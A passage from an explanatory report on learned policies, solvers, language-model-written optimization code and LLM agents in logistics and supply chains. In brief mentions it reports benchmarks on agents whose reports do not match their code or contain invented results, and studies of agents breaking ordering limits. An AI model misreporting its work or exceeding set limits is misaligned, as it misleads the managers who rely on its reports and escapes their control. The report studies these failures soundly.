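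Here $f_1$ to $f_4$ are short-term and long-term figures for past and forecast sales, and "stock" includes goods on the way. Suppose recent sales are 40 tubs of yogurt and the short-term forecast is 50. If the network gives these figures weights of 0.5 and 1.6 and sets the other two weights to zero, the target is 20 + 80 = 100 tubs. With 38 in stock, the policy orders 62. The fixed reorder rule in the section on heuristics orders the same amount, but the network can set a different target for every product and day.

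The formula makes obvious mistakes less likely, such as ordering a lot of a product that is already overstocked. In a test on later data, with ten training runs for each version, the policy with the formula had a stockout rate 10.1 percentage points lower than the one without it, and its stock moved 6.1 days faster.

The evidence from actual use is encouraging but less well controlled. In July 2024 Alibaba tried the policy on 10% of its imported products. Relative to the other 90%, their stockout rate fell by 0.83 percentage points and their stock moved 9.5 days faster. But the company had picked products with serious inventory problems, and some would probably have improved anyway. For the main rollout in April 2025, it compared the results with a simulation of its previous methods under the same delays. Stock moved one day faster for imported products and two days faster for domestic ones,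 with no clear change in stockouts. Alibaba puts the annual saving in capital costs at 13.3 million yuan. The rollout results are more believable than the trial's, although they depend on the simulation, and the previous methods already included some reinforcement learning.

Other large retailers are working on similar policies that also combine machine learning with operations research. In September 2025, JD.com ran a 30-day field test of a policy trained first with guidance from operations research and then by reinforcement learning. The test covered 331 products and, according to *ORPR* (2025), brought significant savings. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon built known properties of good ordering policies into the network in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025).

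Alibaba's operational system automatically converts business goals into reward weights. Someone who changed those goals could shift orders for a million product-warehouse combinations at the next retraining, which the company aims to do about every six weeks. Alibaba previously trained separate models for separate groups of products, so an error in one model would have spread less widely.

### Learned guidance inside solvers

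A model can also help a conventional solver without producing the plan. For example, a model trained on past problems could replace the hand-made rules an exact solver uses to choose cuts. In the truck-loading example, two good cuts let the solver finish after one case instead of nine. A bad choice among valid cuts would slow the solver but would not invalidate its proof.

The proof is weaker if the model is allowed to remove options to save time. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the best load leaves out shipment B, and removes B from the options. The solver then loads A alone, worth 60, and correctly proves that no load without B is better. The best load, B and C together, is worth 89.

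Heuristics can use learned guidance too. LKH improves a route by exchanging legs, and saves time by considering only a few promising legs at each stop. NeuroLKH, from 2021, replaces the hand-made ranking of those legs with a learned one. Queiroga and colleagues say that combining machine learning with heuristics has produced notable results when a plan is needed quickly. But Ba and colleagues cite SoftDist, a 2024 study that questioned whether learned scores for legs contribute much to a popular family of travelling salesman solvers.

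### Plans without a proof

Neither a neural routing solver nor a heuristic such as HGS returns a bound on how much better another plan could be. A company that switched from HGS to a neural solver would still lose predictability, because a neural solver can be within 1% of the best plan on familiar problems and 20% away on unfamiliar ones.

As with heuristics, comparing the plan with one from a second program would reveal the loss better than checking for broken rules. But a company that ran a strong heuristic every day for this purpose could use the heuristic's plan instead. Comparing plans on only a sample of days takes less work, although it could miss a model that behaves badly only rarely.

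Learned inventory policies are harder to check because there is no known best order to compare theirs with, and when a policy outputs only a quantity, analysts have no separate forecast to examine. With Alibaba's formula, analysts can inspect a target stock level and five weights, but they can't see why the network produced those weights.

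## Language models that write optimization models and heuristics

Every solver and heuristic described so far needs an expert to set it up, either by turning the company's rules into formulas or by inventing the changes that a heuristic tries. Language models can now do part of this work. They can read a description of a business problem, write the objective and constraints as code, and run a solver on them. They can also write heuristics, such as a rule for choosing which stops to remove in ruin-and-recreate.

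Whether a language model writes an optimization model or a heuristic, other software computes the plan. *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (Xiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model that writes formulations doesn't replace the optimizer, because a solver or search algorithm still does the optimizing.

A language model can also try to write down a route directly. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test in which this worked badly beyond about 20 variables, and simple heuristics beat every language model on the travelling salesman problem. A later model, trained for the purpose, came within 1% to 8% of the best answer on seven kinds of hard problem. But it has to solve each new problem from scratch, whereas a program that a language model has written can run every day with almost no computation.

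### The write, run, revise loop

Suppose a dispatcher describes the three shipments from the section on exact solvers and adds that B and C are for rival chains that refuse to share a truck. The language model has to write the same mixed-integer program as before, plus the constraint $x_B+x_C\le 1$. Now no two shipments can travel together, so the best load is A alone, worth 60.

Models often get something wrong on the first attempt, so developers let them try again:

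1. The model writes a program that states the problem and calls a solver.
2. A Python environment runs the program and returns the result or an error message.
3. The model reads the output and revises the program, for instance by correcting a variable name or adding a constraint.
4. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of attempts.

*Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this loop on 2,634 problems from nine benchmarks, using 11 versions of Alibaba's Qwen model. The models had no access to the correct answers, so their only feedback came from running the code. The table shows the average accuracy of five of the models.

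| Model (parameters in billions) | One attempt | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.58% | 36.81% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.53% | 66.99% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46.47% | 65.21% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.47% | 72.48% |

The loop helped 10 of the 11 models, and the exception could solve almost nothing. The huge gain for Qwen3-14B probably reflects its poor first attempts more than the strength of the loop. The smaller Qwen3-8B got 58% right in one attempt, so many of the 14B model's failures must have been easy to repair.

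Luo and colleagues also had the model write out the formulation before any code and keep the formulation up to date. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by another 2.3 percentage points but used 84% more text. It made practically no difference to Qwen3.6-27B. All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the effect of the loop is more informative than the scores.

### Code that runs but solves the wrong problem

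If the language model leaves out the rule that B and C can't share a truck, the solver loads both, with a combined value of 89. This produces no error message, so the loop doesn't correct the omission.

Peran and colleagues call this a silent formulation failure. They cite research in which only 21% to 31% of failures were pure coding errors, which error messages reveal. On a set of 190 retail problems with several interacting rules, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote code that gave the solver a workable problem 91.1% of the time, but its formulation was correct only 0.5% of the time. Claude Opus gave the solver a workable problem less often, 72.1% of the time, but its formulation was correct 22.6% of the time.

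One remedy, ReLoop, changes the numbers in a constraint and checks whether the result changes. In the truck example, lifting the ban on sharing should raise the value of the best load from 60 to 89. If the value is 89 with or without the ban, the code has left the ban out. ReLoop raised Claude Opus's rate of correct formulations from 22.6% to 31.1%. The method can't settle every case, because the result also stays the same when the code includes a rule that doesn't affect today's plan.

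Benchmark scores for this job are also less precise than they look, because 15% to 54% of the answers in the benchmarks' keys are wrong. Peran and colleagues therefore treat published scores as upper bounds. But an error in the key can also cause a correct formulation to be marked wrong, so the true scores could be higher or lower than the published ones.

### Tests that resemble an analyst's job

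*ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 107 tasks like those an analyst at a company gets, with a brief, several data files and rules scattered among them. A textbook problem, by contrast, states everything in a paragraph or two. The agent had 45 minutes to study the files and write a program, which then had five minutes to produce a plan.

A hidden checker gave no credit to plans that broke a hard constraint. It compared the other plans with a reference plan and, where possible, with a proven bound. A passing plan could be worse than the reference, but only by less than a fifth of the gap between the reference and the bound. For example, if the reference plan cost \$1,000 and the bound was \$990, a plan had to cost less than \$1,002 to pass.

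The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 using the company's Codex coding tool, passed 35.51% of all tasks and 20.59% of the hard ones. Some of the failures are due to the strict threshold. On medium-difficulty tasks, GPT-5.4's average feasibility score was 0.68 out of 1, but it passed only 39%.

Across all agents, 54.8% of failed attempts went wrong in the modelling, such as by missing a rule or writing a formulation too large to solve. More computing time would not have fixed most of these. Transport was among the hardest areas.

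The differences between the top agents mean little, because most results come from a single run. All agents received general written guidance on operations research. When Li and colleagues removed it, GPT-5.4's number of passes, calculated from its pass rates, rose from 38 to 42.

These agents used models from spring 2026 or earlier. Newer models do well on *OR-License* (2026), an arguably more realistic benchmark of 31 problems from consulting projects for which clients paid a total of \$3.68 million. Agents work from the original client materials, without an expert to restate the problem. The best agent passed the strict feasibility test 88.39% of the time and scored 0.87 on the benchmark's DAQ measure, on which the experts' own solutions score 1. Counting only valid plans, several models produced better plans than the experts.

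The benchmarks use different tasks and pass marks, so the rise from 35.51% to 88.39% doesn't measure progress. Still, GPT-5.4's result is a poor guide to what agents can do now. In the newer result, about one attempt in nine still broke a rule, which is too many for a company to use the plans unchecked.

Large problems remain difficult when the model has only one try. *The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest model matched the commercial solver Gurobi on 39% of large problems, where a match meant finding a plan within 1% of Gurobi's in no more time. This was hard because the model had to design an algorithm that could compete with a leading solver, without testing and improving it first. The organizers have started a competition for agents that can test and improve their algorithms.

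Few companies need a new formulation every day, and most agent-based tools don't write one. According to *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026), most of what these tools do still depends on existing optimization models.

### Reports that don't match the code

A manager who can't read the formulation has to rely on the agent's report. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent's formulation, code and report agree with each other. Its tasks use everyday business language, and each contains a trap.

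In one task, a workshop cuts customers' orders from rolls of material. Minimizing waste, the goal of the textbook cutting problem, is the lowest of the company's four priorities. Orders arrive throughout the day with deadlines of 50 or 70 minutes, and fetching a roll from storage takes 30 minutes. The important decisions are therefore which three rolls to keep in the workshop and how long to wait for more orders before cutting.

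Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest overall score of the five models, about 2.9 out of 5, but scored only about 1.65 on whether its formulation was correct. The models were generally better at writing code that matched their formulation than at getting the formulation right. Only Kimi-K2.5 scored near zero on whether running its code reproduced the results in its report. Invented results were therefore less of a problem than accurate reports of an incorrect formulation, which are harder to catch because rerunning the code reproduces every number.

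The scores are low partly because of the marking scheme. In one task, a program that tries every way of dividing 12 employees into two teams finds the correct answer, but its formulation gets at most 2 out of 5 because it doesn't use the method the researchers had in mind. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, did part of the grading, which might have favoured Claude. All five models are also well behind current ones.

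### Repairing a faulty model

Analysts also have to repair formulations that stop working, often because someone has entered a wrong number. Suppose a contract requires both A and B to go on the truck. Their recorded weights total 11 tonnes and the limit is 10, so no plan is possible. The solver can list a minimal set of conflicting constraints, here the two requirements and the weight limit, but the list doesn't show what is wrong. Raising the limit to 11 tonnes would let the solver find a plan, but that plan could overload the truck. If someone typed B's weight as 5 tonnes instead of 4, the right repair is to correct the weight.

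In *OptiRepair*, Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2026) planted ten kinds of error in optimization models of supply chains with two to five stages. A repair counted as successful if the solver found a plan and the plan passed checks from inventory theory, such as a limit on how much orders may fluctuate.

The best general-purpose models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 42.2% of the time on 284 test problems, compared with an average of 21.3% for all 22 general-purpose models. About a quarter of the repairs that let the solver find a plan failed the other checks. Overstated demand was among the hardest errors to repair, and the leading general-purpose models repaired at most 7% of those cases. The conflicting constraints can be several stages away from the overstated figure.

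Ao and colleagues also trained two small models, with 8 billion parameters each, on this kind of repair, and together the models succeeded 81.7% of the time. Targeted training helped, but the test used the same generator and ten kinds of error as the training, so the small models might do much worse on an unfamiliar mistake. The general models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably narrow the gap. Better instructions alone were unreliable, since adding hints about supply chains raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate by 7.4 percentage points but lowered GPT-5.2's by 24.1.

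### Automatic heuristic design

Language models do much better when the problem is already well specified. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, tested them on inventory control, queueing networks and the choice of which products to offer. In the harder version of the test, the model got one prompt describing a class of problems and had to return an algorithm before seeing the test cases. The strongest model, gpt-5.6-sol, matched or beat the best methods from recent papers on almost all of them. Performance rose sharply between models released less than eight months apart. These results and the modelling failures in ORAgentBench suggest that understanding what the company wants is now a bigger obstacle than designing the algorithm.

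In routing, experts have refined heuristics for decades, so a single prompt is less likely to produce an improvement. Researchers usually keep an existing heuristic and have a language model rewrite one part of it many times, a method called automatic heuristic design. Xie and colleagues used it to improve the ruin step of AILS-II, the strong routing heuristic from the benchmark in the previous section:

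1. A program sends OpenAI's GPT-4o an existing ruin rule and its code. It asks for something completely different, a modified version, or the same rule with other settings.
2. GPT-4o returns a short description and new Java code.
3. The program runs the whole heuristic with the new code on ten routing problems, twice each, and calculates the average gap.
4. It adds promising rules to a population of 25, from which it draws the examples for later requests.

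The search made about 1,000 calls to the language model and found its best rule after about 350 samples. The rule picks a customer at random and removes others inside a circle around it, widening the circle until it contains enough customers.

Running the code was essential because the language model could not reliably predict which rules were worth testing. When Xie and colleagues asked it to do so for 375 rules, a vote among three of its answers was right only about 61% of the time.

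On the 100 problems of the X set, the new rule had an average gap of 0.0672%, against 0.0702% for AILS-II. It was significantly better on nine problems and significantly worse on one, with no significant difference on the other 90. For a fleet that drives a million kilometres a year, the average improvement would save 30 km. A simple hand-written rule that removes a customer's nearest neighbours did almost as well, with a gap of 0.0687%. The 100 test problems included the ten that guided the search, so the new rule's advantage may be slightly overstated.

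The results on very large problems are more impressive. The new rule produced record plans for eight of ten problems with 3,000 to 30,000 customers, none of which had guided the search. Those runs lasted ten seconds per customer, about three and a half days for the largest problem. Xie and colleagues don't report equally long runs of AILS-II, so the extra time may explain some of the records. But the new rule had a smaller average gap than AILS-II in shorter runs of equal length, so it is probably better at this scale.

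### A picking rule in a Polish warehouse

The logistics provider FM Logistic already uses a heuristic of this kind in a warehouse in Poland with more than 17,700 picking locations, where workers on electric trucks collect cartons. The warehouse's software decides which orders to combine into one tour. The old method chose one step at a time and was poor at coordinating tours across the building.

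FM Logistic gave this method to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has Gemini models write variations of a program, tests them and builds on the best. *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026) explains how the company scored thousands of candidates on 60 real tours, with the goal of minimizing the distance per pick. Candidates lost points if they overloaded a truck, missed an order, assigned a box twice, let old orders wait behind new ones or took too long to run.

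The winning program starts each tour from a dense cluster of items. It rules out unsuitable orders with a quick filter and calculates exact distances only for the rest. If it can't fill a truck efficiently, it returns the orders to the pool for a later tour.

The new program was 10.4% more efficient than the old one and is now in production. The company expects it to save over 15,000 km of travel a year at full scale. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) repeats these figures but adds no independent evidence.

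The gain is much larger than in the routing experiment, probably because the old method was much further from the best possible plan than AILS-II was. However, Klimowicz and Nawalgaria work for the customer and the vendor, and they report no test on tours that weren't used to choose the program. The 60 tours cover little more than an hour of work. A program that suited that hour especially well would look better in the test than in daily use, so the production figures would be more informative.

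### Written rules against neural networks

The most careful of these comparisons concerns a method for large routing problems. The method starts with a complete plan, picks a group of neighbouring routes, and uses a heuristic to plan new routes for their customers. The new routes replace the old ones if they are cheaper, and the process repeats. The difficulty is choosing which routes to re-plan, because re-planning a group that is already good wastes time.

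In *Revisiting Learning to Delegate*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write a rule for this choice. The model made 157 proposals. After each one, it received feedback on how well the proposal had worked, but it didn't see its earlier code. The researchers then tested 12 finalists on a separate set of problems and picked the best.

They compared it with two neural networks from a 2021 project and with Centroid, that project's simple hand-made rule. Centroid groups nearby routes and prioritizes areas it has selected less often. The table shows how much each method reduced the cost of the starting plan. The "familiar" problems resemble those used to guide GPT-6 Astra and those used to train the networks.

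| Test problems and re-planning heuristic | GPT-6 Astra's rule | Centroid | Network trained on uniform maps | Network trained on clustered and mixed maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, 500 customers, LKH | 5.20% | 5.27% | 5.35% | 5.37% |
| Unfamiliar, 500 customers, LKH | 7.51% | 7.55% | 7.27% | 7.00% |
| Unfamiliar, 1,000 customers, LKH | 4.10% | 4.06% | 3.73% | 3.50% |
| Unfamiliar, 2,000 customers, LKH | 2.71% | 2.70% | 2.22% | 2.09% |
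| Unfamiliar, 500 customers, HGS | 7.84% | 7.91% | 7.88% | 7.80% |
| Unfamiliar, 1,000 customers, HGS | 4.53% | 4.56% | 4.44% | 4.35% |
| Unfamiliar, 2,000 customers, HGS | 3.16% | 3.14% | 3.08% | 2.91% |

On unfamiliar problems, GPT-6 Astra's rule clearly beat the neural networks in eight of 12 comparisons, with no clear difference in the other four. But it never clearly beat Centroid, and on familiar problems it was slightly worse than all three alternatives. Its advantage over the networks therefore seems to come mainly from the networks' trouble with unfamiliar data, which neural routing solvers share, rather than from a new idea about routing.

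Two of the other finalists did slightly better than the chosen rule in every test, and both clearly beat Centroid on the unfamiliar 1,000-customer problems with LKH. This suggests that the search found better rules than the one Wang and colleagues selected, but the evidence is weaker because they added these two finalists only after seeing the first results.

The whole search cost about \$110 in confirmed charges and took 22 hours of computing. At that price, a company could repeat it for its own depots and customers, although some searches may find better results than others by chance. Peran and colleagues note that FunSearch, an early system of this type, found its best-known mathematical result in only 4 of 140 runs.

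### Ordinary, readable code

Both jobs produce an ordinary program. After GPT-6 Astra had written its rule, the routing software could run it without calling a language model again. Engineers can store a tested version of the program. They can also compare it line by line with the next version and change it by hand, which they can't do with the weights of a learned policy.

But they need to read the code itself, not only the model's description of it. One of the three best ruin rules in Xie and colleagues is described as taking account of each customer's recent activity. The printed code keeps a number for each customer, but it resets all the numbers to the same value every time the rule runs. It changes a customer's number only after selecting that customer, and then doesn't consider the customer again during that run, so the numbers have no effect. A performance test wouldn't have revealed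 this, because the rule still had a smaller average gap than AILS-II.

The harm that bad code can do depends on what it controls. The rule in Wang and colleagues only chooses which routes to re-plan, and separate code checks that the new routes are legal and cheaper, so a bad rule would waste time but couldn't overload a truck. A formulation has no such check, because it defines which plans are legal. To find a missing constraint, someone has to compare the code with the dispatcher's original request.

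## Language-model agents in planning and dispatch

An agent still needs the language model while it runs, unlike a finished formulation or heuristic. It calls the model every time something happens, for example when a carrier emails that a truck will be late. Older planning software can use that news only after someone has entered it in the right field. An agent can read the email, look up the shipment and choose which program to run next. With permission, it can also write the result into the company's order, transport or warehouse system.

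Developers connect the language model to tools, each with a description and a list of inputs. When the model outputs a request for the yogurt stock at store 2, ordinary software runs the query and adds the answer to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a step limit. An agent's execution authority therefore depends on its tools. An agent that can only read data can't book a truck, although it could persuade a person to book one.

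### One late truck

*A new era of supply chain resiliency and efficiency*, from the planning-software company Blue Yonder, describes a future scenario in which a storm threatens a truckload of perishable goods. The transportation manager gets an alert in Microsoft Teams and brings in a logistics agent with one click.

Suppose the truck carries yogurt for four stores, and each store will miss 150 sales before it arrives. At 60 cents of profit per sale, the delay costs \$360. A hypothetical agent could handle the case like this:

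| What the agent does | Where the company can require approval |
|---|---|
| Reads the carrier's email and finds the shipment | Before the agent gets access to the records |
| Calls a forecasting model to estimate the missed sales | Before the agent uses the estimate |
| Asks a route optimizer to price some alternatives | Before the run, when a planner can add alternatives or constraints |
| Compares the results and recommends a plan | When a manager chooses the plan |
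| Emails the stores and the carrier | Before each message goes out |
| Writes the new order and route into the company's systems | Before the change takes effect |
| Reads the replies and starts again if someone refuses | Before the agent tries a different plan |

An agent's choice of which plans to submit to the optimizer can matter more than the final approval. Suppose a replacement truck would prevent all the missed sales but cost \$420, while waiting would cost \$360. An agent that compares only these two options will recommend waiting. But another truck is already going to two of the stores and could take extra yogurt for \$60. The other two stores would still lose \$180 between them, so this plan would cost \$240. The optimizer can't price a plan that the agent never submits, and a manager who sees two correct figures may not notice that a cheaper option was left out.

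Outgoing messages also need attention, because a carrier might treat a friendly "yes, that price is fine" as a booking. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models acting as buyer and seller chat freely about an order but form a contract only when one side accepts in a separate, structured field. A company could likewise tell its carriers that only a confirmation from its transport system counts as a booking.

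### Five grades of authority

Agents differ in how much they can do without a person:

1. An agent that answers questions might explain why the yogurt is late.
2. An agent that recommends proposes a new route, which a person then enters.
3. An agent that acts after approval prepares the change and carries it out once a person agrees.
4. An agent that acts within preset limits might reroute trucks on its own if the extra cost is under \$100, and pass anything more expensive to a manager.
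5. An agent that acts freely carries out any plan its tools allow.

The same agent can have several grades. It might email stores freely but need approval to hire a truck.

A preset limit is reliable only if software outside the language model enforces it. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases in a simulated supply chain. Both are old models, and newer ones follow instructions better, but an instruction still can't block an order that exceeds the limit. *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (2024) describes a simulation in which the models were instructed to order at most 100 units and the code enforced the same maximum.

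### What companies say their agents do

Companies more readily describe what their agents do than how much authority the agents have. The table relies on statements by vendors and customers, who have an interest in making the technology look good. The DHL entry comes from the announcement of a partnership with the startup HappyRobot (DHL Group, 2025), and the others come from Microsoft's *Supply Chain 2.0*. The grades are inferences from these descriptions.

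| Agent | What it does, according to the company | Probable grade | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| o9's planning agents | Retrieve data and write full demand reviews | Answers questions | Whether a review can change a plan |
| Microsoft's CargoPilot | Compares routes, transport modes, costs and emissions, and recommends shipments | Recommends | How often people overrule it |
| Blue Yonder's Inventory Ops Agent | Spots mismatches between supply and demand and recommends fixes, such as another source | Recommends | Whether a customer can let it act |
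| Uniper's system for materials and services | Organizes approvals and actions in SAP's software | Acts after approval | Which actions need approval |
| HappyRobot's agents at DHL | Autonomously handle calls and emails about appointments, drivers and urgent warehouse matters | Acts within preset limits | What they may agree to |
| C.H. Robinson's quoting agents | Give customers freight quotes | Acts within preset limits | What limits apply to prices |

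The grade for DHL's agents is based partly on their workload, which CMOtech Asia's *DHL Supply Chain boosts efficiency with AI agents from HappyRobot* (2025) puts at hundreds of thousands of emails and millions of minutes of calls a year. Nobody could approve every sentence of a phone call in advance, so the agents must have some freedom to act. But agreeing on a delivery time commits DHL to much less than buying freight would.

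The number of agents a company has is a poor measure of their power, since a hundred agents that explain forecasts would have less execution authority than one that could book trucks. Microsoft reports more than 25 "agents and applications" in its own supply chain and aims for over 100 agents by the end of 2026. Slides on DHL's website, apparently from Microsoft, put the figure at more than 70. These totals mix agents with other applications.

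Blue Yonder wants to move its customers toward the higher grades. In *Supply chain agents replace apps as Blue Yonder rethinks work*, Wilson (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Duncan Angove, describes operators who set "intent, guardrails, objectives" and manage agents instead of clicking through screens. The company's designers are also removing steps that they think no longer need a person's confirmation. These plans show where the product is heading, but not how much authority customers have granted so far.

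### Who calculates the order

Kinaxis, another planning-software company, offers agents that run scenario simulations on its platform, according to Microsoft. The language model chooses which scenarios to simulate and what to do with the results, while older software does the calculations.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to divide the work between a standard ordering rule and a language model, Gemini 3 Flash. The tests used 1,320 simulated inventory problems, some with invented demand and some with real sales from the fashion retailer H&M. The standard rule calculates a target stock level from past demand, subtracts the goods in stock and on the way, and caps the resulting order. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand without ever having stock left over.

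| Method | All problems | Invented demand, predictable delivery | Real demand, predictable delivery | Random delays and lost orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.445 | 0.677 | 0.486 | 0.154 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 | 0.630 | 0.488 | 0.353 |
| Rule recommends, model sets the order | 0.538 | 0.689 | 0.525 | 0.385 |
| Model estimates demand and delivery, rule sets the order | 0.501 | 0.709 | 0.537 | 0.218 |

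When deliveries were predictable, letting the rule make the final calculation gave the best results. The language model helped most when demand rose or fell in a way it could recognize, as demand for swimwear does with the seasons. When demand fluctuated around a constant average, the rule alone did best, because the model sometimes mistook noise for a trend.

The model's large advantage in the last column comes from an unusually harsh test in which a quarter of orders never arrived. The rule kept counting lost orders as goods on the way, whereas the model could infer that they were lost. A programmer could fix much of this problem by making the rule write off overdue orders. The experiment shows that a language model can make up for what a simple rule misses, but it doesn't show that the model beats the best conventional software.

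The language model's orders also responded less to costs than the rule's did. As missed sales became more expensive relative to leftover stock, the newsvendor target rose from a 50% to a 95% chance of covering demand. The share of periods that ended with leftover stock rose from 47% to 60% under the rule, but only from 74% to 76% when the model worked alone. The model therefore held too much stock when leftovers were expensive. If a manager changes the costs in such a system, the orders may hardly change.

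Baek and colleagues also had 69 people in a classroom manage three of the products. People who saw the agent's recommendation and reasoning before setting each order averaged 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the agent alone. When people could only give the agent general guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464. This is good evidence that human approval can improve decisions as well as prevent disasters. But each participant managed one product at a time, and a planner responsible for thousands of products would have much less time for each order.

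### Language models in the Beer Game

Most experiments with several firms use the Beer Game, a management exercise from the 1960s. A factory supplies a distributor, which supplies a wholesaler, which supplies a retailer. Every week, each firm decides how much to order and pays for leftover stock and unfilled orders. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and deliveries typically take two weeks.

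People who play the game tend to produce the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more widely the further a firm is from the customer. One cause is that players ignore goods already on order. A retailer that is 4 cases short may order 4 extra cases two weeks in a row, because the first 4 have not arrived yet. The wholesaler takes the larger orders for real demand and may make the same mistake on a larger scale.

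Language models make this mistake too. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 separately. The models ran all four firms in a supply chain for 20 periods in each of 32 repetitions, with customer demand varying randomly between 0 and 8 units. Order variance grew by 74% to 82% along the chain. A simple ordering rule that tracked recent demand and counted goods in transit produced no statistically significant growth. A statistical analysis of the models' orders showed that they gave too little weight to goods in transit.

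The stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, had lower costs and steadier orders when they ran the whole chain. But when a stronger model ran only the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory, with weaker models elsewhere, that firm's costs fell and the chain's total costs rose. Jiang and colleagues had told each agent to minimize its own firm's costs, and the stronger model did this better at the other firms' expense. A real company that upgrades its agent could unintentionally raise its suppliers' costs in the same way.

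Language models have had mixed results on cost when compared with standard ordering policies. *InvAgent* (2024) tested them in a multi-firm supply chain against base-stock, a policy that orders up to a fixed target. With a hand-written strategy in its instructions, the language-model system lost less money than base-stock under four of five demand patterns. Under constant demand, for example, it lost 200, compared with 296 for base-stock. The exception was seasonal demand, where it lost 421, compared with 274. A policy trained by reinforcement learning did best under most of the patterns. Language models have improved much since 2024, so these figures may understate what current ones could do.

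### Different orders from the same situation

Unlike a conventional ordering rule, a language model may return different orders for the same data, because it usually picks its words partly at random. Long and colleagues measured the consequences by running the Beer Game 30 times with identical customer demand. Each game covered 25 weeks, and the same model ran all four firms.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
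|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Without extra training, Qwen-3 4B's average cost was 77% below that of student teams, and GPT-5 mini's was 33% below. This comparison doesn't show whether the models would beat the ordering software that companies already have. The worst runs are also a concern, because a company goes through each week only once and can't average the results of repeated runs.

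The differences between runs grew along the chain. Long and colleagues compare how much a firm's order in a given week varies between runs with how much its customer's order varies:

$$\Psi=\frac{\text{variance of the firm's order across runs}}{\text{variance of its customer's order across runs}}$$

Suppose the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 cases in the same week of three runs, while the wholesaler orders 4, 8 and 12. The average order is 8 for both, but $\Psi$ is 16. Any value above 1 means the instability grows from one firm to the next. The instability also tended to grow over time, because an unusual order in week 5 changes the stock that the week 8 order depends on. The runs differed substantially even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week.

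Changing the language model can undo the benefit of a good agent design. In *EnterpriseBench*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) put an agent in charge of the retailer while fixed rules ran the other three firms. Customer demand jumped from 100 to 400 units early in the game. Of nine agent designs, the one in which several copies of the model discuss the order had the lowest cost with DeepSeek-V3 (about 19,400) but the highest with GPT-4.1 (about 54,700). If the results vary between runs as much as those of Long and colleagues, part of this difference is chance. Even so, a company that replaces the model inside a working agent should test the agent again.

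### Making the orders steadier

Long and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among 10 or even 100 answers for each order did not solve the problem. Voting removes occasional slips, but not a mistake the model makes most of the time, such as ignoring goods in transit.

Giving the agents more information had mixed effects. Jiang and colleagues found that sharing every firm's stock and backlog made orders steadier for all four models. Long and colleagues found that sharing stock data helped little and often made the swings worse, while sharing the current week's customer demand cut costs by 18% for GPT-5 mini and 7% for Qwen-3 4B. For their more advanced models, adding five weeks of history and an analysis of it was worse than sharing current demand alone. The two teams used different models and demand patterns, so neither result reliably predicts what would happen at a particular company.

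Training helped most. Long and colleagues had Qwen-3 4B play many games with invented demand and rewarded orders that led to lower costs. When one shared model learned from all four firms' experience, costs in the test fell by 40%. When they instead trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no extra training. This is a serious obstacle in practice because the firms in a real supply chain are usually separate companies that may not want to share data.

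A spending limit requires no training or shared data. Long and colleagues capped the agents' total spending at twice total customer demand, which stopped them from placing huge orders in response to a shortage. For Qwen-3 4B without extra training, the cap cut the highest cost by 45% and reduced the variation between runs from 26% to 12%. The average cost fell by 22% in this comparison, although the paper elsewhere reports a saving of only 3%. The right limit is hard to choose when future demand is uncertain. A cap of twice normal demand would stop an agent from ordering five times too much, but it would also leave shelves empty if demand really tripled.

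## How widely each kind of system is used

Solvers, heuristics and rules are decades older than learned policies and agents, so they may well still make most routing and planning decisions. No public count of logistics decisions by type of software seems to exist, so this claim rests on weaker evidence from descriptions of individual companies' systems and surveys of managers.

### Which software makes which decision

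The table shows what makes the choice in some well-documented systems.

| Decision | Company | What makes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Daily delivery routes | UPS | Heuristics |
| Routes and loading of grocery trucks | Walmart | Heuristics, which staff can overrule |
| Number of trailers between parcel terminals | A large parcel carrier | A standing plan, which planners adjust by hand |
| Where to build distribution centers | Walmart | A MIP inside a heuristic |
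| Which carrier to hire | Many North American retailers | An optimization model once a year, then a rule for each load |
| Store orders | A European supermarket chain | A forecast and a newsvendor formula, which employees can overrule |
| Warehouse stock | Zalando | A reorder rule, with numbers from a machine-learned forecast and an optimizer |
| Warehouse stock | Alibaba | A learned policy |

FM Logistic's picking program counts as a heuristic here, although a language model wrote it.

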